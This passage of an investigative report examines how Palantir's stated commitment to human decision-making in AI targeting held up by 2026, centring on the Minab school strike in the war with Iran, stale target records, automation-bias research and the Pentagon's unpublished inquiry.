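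That was often true before AI. Pilots have long attacked targets that somebody else chose, and relied on that person to have examined the evidence. So the automated strike can still satisfy paragraph 22 if an officer earlier in the chain has examined it properly. If she has only tapped "approve" on a tablet, neither she nor the pilot has made the decision Palantir described to the Lords. If a superior applied Palantir's own test of accountability and questioned them both after a bad strike, the pilot might say that the target came from the system, and the officer might say that the system had rated it highly.

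Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defence lead, told Janes on 6 May that a human remains in the loop. She also said the system could adapt to the military's requirement, "to the extent that it [the military] wants to automate targeting", within legal bounds. Both statements can be true only as long as the military wants a human in the loop. American law doesn't forbid autonomous weapons, so an American customer could automate a great deal while staying within legal bounds. Palantir representatives also indicated that some European militaries were further along than others in connecting sensors to weapons automatically.

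Scully was describing what the software could be adapted to do. She did not say that any customer had asked for a strike without human approval, or that Palantir would refuse such a request.

### The pitch on civilian protection

In November 2026 Palantir gave more prominence to its argument about civilian protection. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links this to the difficulties the company expected in a divided Washington. The political timing doesn't make the argument insincere. Palantir had already said in its submission that decision-support software should prioritize information about possible harm to civilians (paragraph 37), and had mentioned lists of places that an army must not strike (paragraph 22).

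Airwars and The Intercept published their study of Somalia on the day TIME's article appeared. Palantir was therefore asking for trust on a point that the public evidence did not support, though that evidence concerned much older software.

The platform can record decisions, so the Pentagon could probably count how often a warning about civilians led an officer to cancel or change a strike, and how often officers overrode one. Outsiders would learn more from even a rough count than from the pitch.

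Palantir's new emphasis is on sparing civilians, a result that a fully automatic system could in principle achieve. Bowman had warned the Lords in 2023 about a shift from careful procedure towards judging a machine by its performance figures. If Palantir comes to defend its software mainly by the lives it saves, and the software saves more lives alone, the company will have less reason to insist on a human decision.

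### How the statements of 2023 have fared

| What Palantir wrote in 2023 | Its position by 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The final decision is human (22) | There is "always a human in the loop" | Kept |
| It should remain human (22) | Militaries decide who makes which decision | Passed to the customer |
| Most autonomous weapons are beyond current technology (26–27) | Automation can go as far as the military wants, within the law | Passed to the customer |
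| Builders should pursue speed and quality together (28) | Targeting is faster and more accurate; speed follows from efficiency | Reworded |
| Screens can help users question the output (32) | Users can examine proposed actions and the data behind them | Kept |
| Screens can even require it (32) | Review is the default in the general platform, and customers can remove it | Passed to the customer |
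| Companies should not describe software as if it were a person (14, 47) | Agents reason, remember and join the team | Dropped |

The third row needs care because Palantir has not withdrawn its doubts about autonomous weapons, and there is no public evidence that it sells a general-purpose one. But the company no longer presents those doubts as a limit on what it offers, so the customer now judges whether the technology is good enough.

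Palantir has a serious defence against the charge of inconsistency. It told the Lords that law, military doctrine and the customer's own procedures "ultimately determine" who is accountable (paragraph 7), and that the people using the software are the accountable decision-makers (paragraph 33). Bowman said in person that "morality should not be outsourced to corporate entities". On this view, Mosley and Scully were applying what the company had always believed. A democratic government decides how its army fights, and a software firm that overruled it would be claiming the kind of veto the Pentagon accused Anthropic of seeking.

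This defence works fairly well for paragraph 22. The words "in our view" marked the statement as an opinion, and a company can hold an opinion about war without forcing it on elected governments. Palantir could still have repeated the opinion in 2026 without infringing anybody's sovereignty. Mosley and Scully didn't say, as they could have, that the company builds what the law allows but thinks a person should always decide.

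It works less well for the parts of the job that Palantir does. The company also told the Lords that "a great deal of responsibility will, and should, rest with the engineers", and Bowman praised firms that build moral responsibility into their work. An army decides which officer may approve a strike, but Palantir's engineers decide what she sees first, how many clicks it takes to reach the original image, and whether she can approve the strike before opening it. They could ship the targeting software with approval locked until she has opened the image, so that any customer who disliked the delay would have to ask on the record for the lock to be removed.

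## 2026: the human check during the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American planners used the Maven Smart System, which still included Anthropic's Claude, although the Pentagon had announced the day before that it was excluding the company. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* reports that Pentagon policy required people to select every target. There is no public evidence that the software attacked anything without them, so there was a human in the loop by Palantir's definition.

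One of the targets on the first day was a primary school in the southern town of Minab, where at least 157 people died, most of them children. Palantir says a person makes the final decision, and that was apparently true of this strike too, but the human check did not prevent it.

### A target every 86 seconds

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. That sounds too fast for anybody to check anything, but it is the pace of a whole command, not of one reviewer. If 20 people were on duty around the clock, as many as the targeting cell in the Army's exercises, each target could have had about 29 minutes of one person's time. Some of the review also took place before the war, which changes the figures a good deal:

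| Reviewers on duty at any time | Time per target if they reviewed all 1,000 in 24 hours | Time per target if they had three days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 86 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 7.2 hours |

Central Command has not published how many people reviewed the list or how long they took, so the pace alone proves little. Some accounts also seem to count Israeli strikes in the total, in which case the Americans had fewer targets to check. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time for review (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). He may be right, but he gave no figure.

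Officials have given reporters better evidence of haste in the weeks around the start of the war. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets within days, according to excerpts from Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation reproduced in Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. In earlier conflicts, matching sites from the military's library of possible targets had taken weeks or months.

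Staff also divided their time unevenly. Yuan (2026), summarising a CNN report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, writes that Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers for targets before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts updated the most threatening targets first, such as missile launchers and aircraft. When the bombing started, the records for many lower-priority sites were still out of date, some by ten years. An average of 29 minutes per target could therefore include an hour spent on a missile launcher and almost no time on a building that had been on the list for years.

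Shyam Sankar of Palantir told Bloomberg TV in March that AI had let American forces carry out more than twice as many strikes a day with significantly fewer analysts, according to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War, Speeding 'Kill Chain'*. If so, analysts spent less than half as much time on each strike as before. This didn't necessarily make the review worse, since the software also took over a lot of copying and searching. But it means the military used at least part of the time it saved to carry out more strikes.

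The first day's pace did not last. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven supported almost all the American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). O'Connor reports that by July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted.

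Claude's role is less clear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One calls it an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together and does not recommend targets directly. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Part of the disagreement may be over wording. A model that summarises and ranks sites already in a database has not created a target, but it affects which site an officer looks at first.

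### How a school stayed on the list

The school building had once been part of a base belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Accounts by Just Security, The Decoder, Yuan, and Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, give this sequence when put together:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
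| 2013 to 2016 | Iranians fence the building off from the base, remove watchtowers and open separate entrances |
| 2018 | A satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings |
| 2019 | An American analyst notices changes and records them in a tool with no connection to the main target database |
| Later years | Staff review the site several more times, but nobody updates the database |
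| Before the war | The databases warn that information on Iranian targets needs updating before use; senior commanders approve strikes anyway |
| 28 February 2026 | Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school |

The analyst's note is the best-known failure. US senator Kaine (2026) complained to the defense secretary that staff kept revalidating the school as a military target after the analyst raised concerns. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in entries. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and Congress's auditors criticised the system in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the one the military uses for targets.

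Each revalidation was presumably also a human check. If the reviewers looked mainly at the existing record, they confirmed only that it was still consistent with itself, so several such reviews would have been little better than one.

The warnings are harder to excuse than the missing note. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites two sources who said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. Yuan places the warnings in MIDB and MARS, while The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes them as alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. These accounts don't make clear whether someone working in Maven would have seen them. But someone with authority knew that many records were old and decided to go ahead with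 the strikes.

The military also had an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that a commander would be unthinkably careless to skip it on the first day of a campaign, according to The Decoder. Nobody has said publicly whether Central Command used it.

The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm might also have caught the mistake, but they had shrunk by about 90 per cent over recent years, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. Torpey reports that nobody on these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

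The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, so a reviewer could probably have found the mistake in a few minutes. But she could also have spent 29 minutes reading only the military's file on the site and approved it in good faith. Extra time helps only if the reviewer uses it to check the record against other sources.

### The dead

Death tolls vary, mostly because early reports were higher. Iranian officials first gave a total of 168. In April the local prosecutor lowered it to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Of the 120 pupils, 73 were boys, though news reports often call the school a girls' school.

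Airwars (2026), in an assessment last updated in October, counts at least 157 dead, including 123 children, and has identified all of them by name. This figure is the best documented because Airwars researchers checked the names against independent sources and reconstructed family trees. Some American reports gave 175 or more. Cohen quotes Iranian state media as reporting that 168 children and 14 adults died, a total of 182. The destruction made many bodies hard to identify, and families recognised some of the children only by a sock or a pencil case.

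### What staff expected Maven to check

According to Bloomberg's sources, staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidate targets, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. The officials said some people at Central Command had relied too much on the software's AI. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence, though Torpey notes that it is unclear why they did.

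Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the contracts leave the government primarily responsible for the quality of the information that goes into Maven. They added that people who use such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies," and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

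If these accounts are right, each side thought the other was doing the check. The officer saw no warning and assumed the record was sound. But the company had not promised to look for stale records, so the lack of a warning didn't show that the record was sound.

An officer can't be expected to know what a procurement contract leaves out, and she may never have seen it. She learns what the software does through training and use. She could easily take a recommendation to mean that the target had already passed some test of accuracy, even if the software had only ranked it by military importance. Palantir could have reduced this confusion by showing the date of the newest image beside each target, or a notice that nobody had confirmed the site's current use. Public accounts do not establish whether Maven's screens showed either in February.

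After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target", according to a person familiar with the work. The features also flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, and have reportedly caught some anomalies. There are no public figures on how many anomalies they catch or how many false alarms they raise.

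The new features suggest that an automated check for stale records was feasible and did not take years to build, but they don't prove that the check would have saved the school. A program that rechecks only the intelligence inside Maven could have flagged old imagery, but it would have missed the analyst's note in the unconnected tool. It would have had to search the public internet to find the school's website.

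In 2023 Palantir told the House of Lords that the builders of such software should improve the speed and the quality of decisions together. Maven sped up the target lists first, and this check on their quality came after the strike. The customer probably shares the blame. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". Still, a company that believes in improving speed and quality together could offer such a check before anybody asks for it.

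The new check could also make people less careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 targets have dangerously old records. Careful reviewers miss five of them, and the software misses four. If the two work independently, together they should miss only about one. But if the reviewers stop looking because they expect the software to catch old records, four get through, only one fewer than before Palantir added the feature. And if the contracts still leave data quality to the government, nobody at Palantir is obliged to find those four.

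### The case that people were to blame

Three weeks after the strike, Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that AI had little to do with the error. He based this on interviews with former officials and people familiar with the campaign. Maven's AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site that would have been on a list the military had compiled over decades. Human analysts had missed changes in satellite pictures or failed to get them into the database. He wrote that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can compare images pixel by pixel and take in far more public information than a person can.

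American officials gave much the same explanation early on. They told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and called it "human error in wartime", as quoted by Klare. People have made such mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and later investigations blamed overwhelmed personnel.

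This argument is convincing about where the error began. The record was wrong years before anyone entered it into Maven. People and institutions were responsible for the missed note, the poorly connected databases and the ignored warnings. Using less AI would not have corrected the record, but a program that searched the internet for every building on the list might have.

It is less convincing as a defence of how people and software worked together. Albergotti wrote six months before Bloomberg reported that some staff had trusted Maven to find outdated information. He says a human review would normally have taken place 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but he does not establish what reviewers did with this target. He concedes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new images with old ones. On that description,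 the human check could not have caught this error even if everyone had followed the usual procedure.

Defense One blames speed more directly, arguing that Maven goes from generating targets to selecting them faster than people can validate each step. The bypassed warnings fit this explanation, since commanders had plans for more strikes than their analysts had time to check. But the software did not force them to attack so many places on the first day. Bloomberg's sources said the administration had demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and senators pointed out in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026) that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

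Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, holds both opinions. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. He also told Albergotti that growing dependence on machines would risk "short-circuiting critical human review." A military with fewer experienced targeteers will find Maven more attractive, and will also have fewer people who can tell when it is wrong.

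Lewis thinks the larger danger is false assumptions that nobody challenges, not whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, such assumptions often led to civilian deaths, and AI that copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error". He wants somebody to check the results afterwards, because otherwise a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

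The law requires the attacker to verify a target, regardless of the terms of any software contract. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It found that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond mere negligence". The finding is not a criminal conviction, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it.

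### Experiments on trusting the machine

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. If Bloomberg's account is right, the staff who expected Maven to flag old records were at risk of the second mistake.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, while others had only their instruments. When the aid failed to mention an event that the instruments showed, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. Both groups had accurate instruments, so the difference came from relying on the aid. The experiment is old and its subjects were not soldiers, but the effect was very large, and the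 students' mistake closely resembles that of an officer who takes the lack of a warning as good news.

More recently, Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and colleagues (2024) examined the other mistake in a military setting. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two studies with more than 500 people. Participants briefly saw a series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then gave its opinion, and they could change their minds. The robot's opinions were random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, doing so about two-thirds of the time in the larger study. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, which is what guessing would produce.

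These people were civilians relying on a fleeting memory, so it was reasonable for them to want help. A trained analyst who can reopen an image should resist bad advice better, but she also has more reason to trust her software because it has been right many times before.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by the former defence official Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested who is most likely to trust a machine too much. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Most of Maven's thousands of users are probably not experts in AI, and if soldiers behave like the people in the study, a short introductory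 course could do harm by giving users confidence in the software before they understand how it fails.

None of these experiments tested reviewers using Maven, so they can't show how much automation bias contributed to the Minab strike, but they make Bloomberg's account more believable. Torpey also describes a recent case outside the laboratory. A special operations analyst used a chatbot that falsely reported nuclear weapon components aboard a Chinese-flagged ship bound for Iran, and American forces nearly boarded the ship.

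The Pentagon could measure the problem by planting errors in practice target lists, which would cost very little compared with the missiles. It could then compare how many errors reviewers catch with and without Maven's recommendations, including at the pace of the first day in Iran.

### The unpublished inquiry

Within a week, the military had finished the first two stages of its usual damage assessment, which indicated that the United States had hit the school, according to Cohen. The Defense Intelligence Agency would normally then carry out a third stage, reviewing all the relevant intelligence, but as of early July nobody had ordered it to. One American official told CNN that a separate investigation by a general from outside Central Command was meant to replace this stage. Another source said that the two could have run at the same time.

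The general submitted an initial report in April. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quoted Cooper as saying on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". AP (2026) noted that by early July, more than 120 days after the strike, there was still no final official account. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold it until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on 3 November, and on 26 November O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

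The official quoted by CNN said part of the delay occurred because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the military. This is plausible, given the history of the target record, but it doesn't explain why Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with people involved in the strike. Cohen's sources said the interviews could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes.

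In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had been used to identify the school. The Pentagon has not answered publicly. Its inspector general's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, which covers Maven's image analysis, is classified, and one of its recommendations is still open.

Palantir's best argument in 2023 for keeping a human in charge was accountability. Investigators have interviewed service members involved in the Minab strike and may have asked them for their reasons. Nine months later, the public does not know who approved the target, what that person saw on the screen, or whether anyone has been held accountable.
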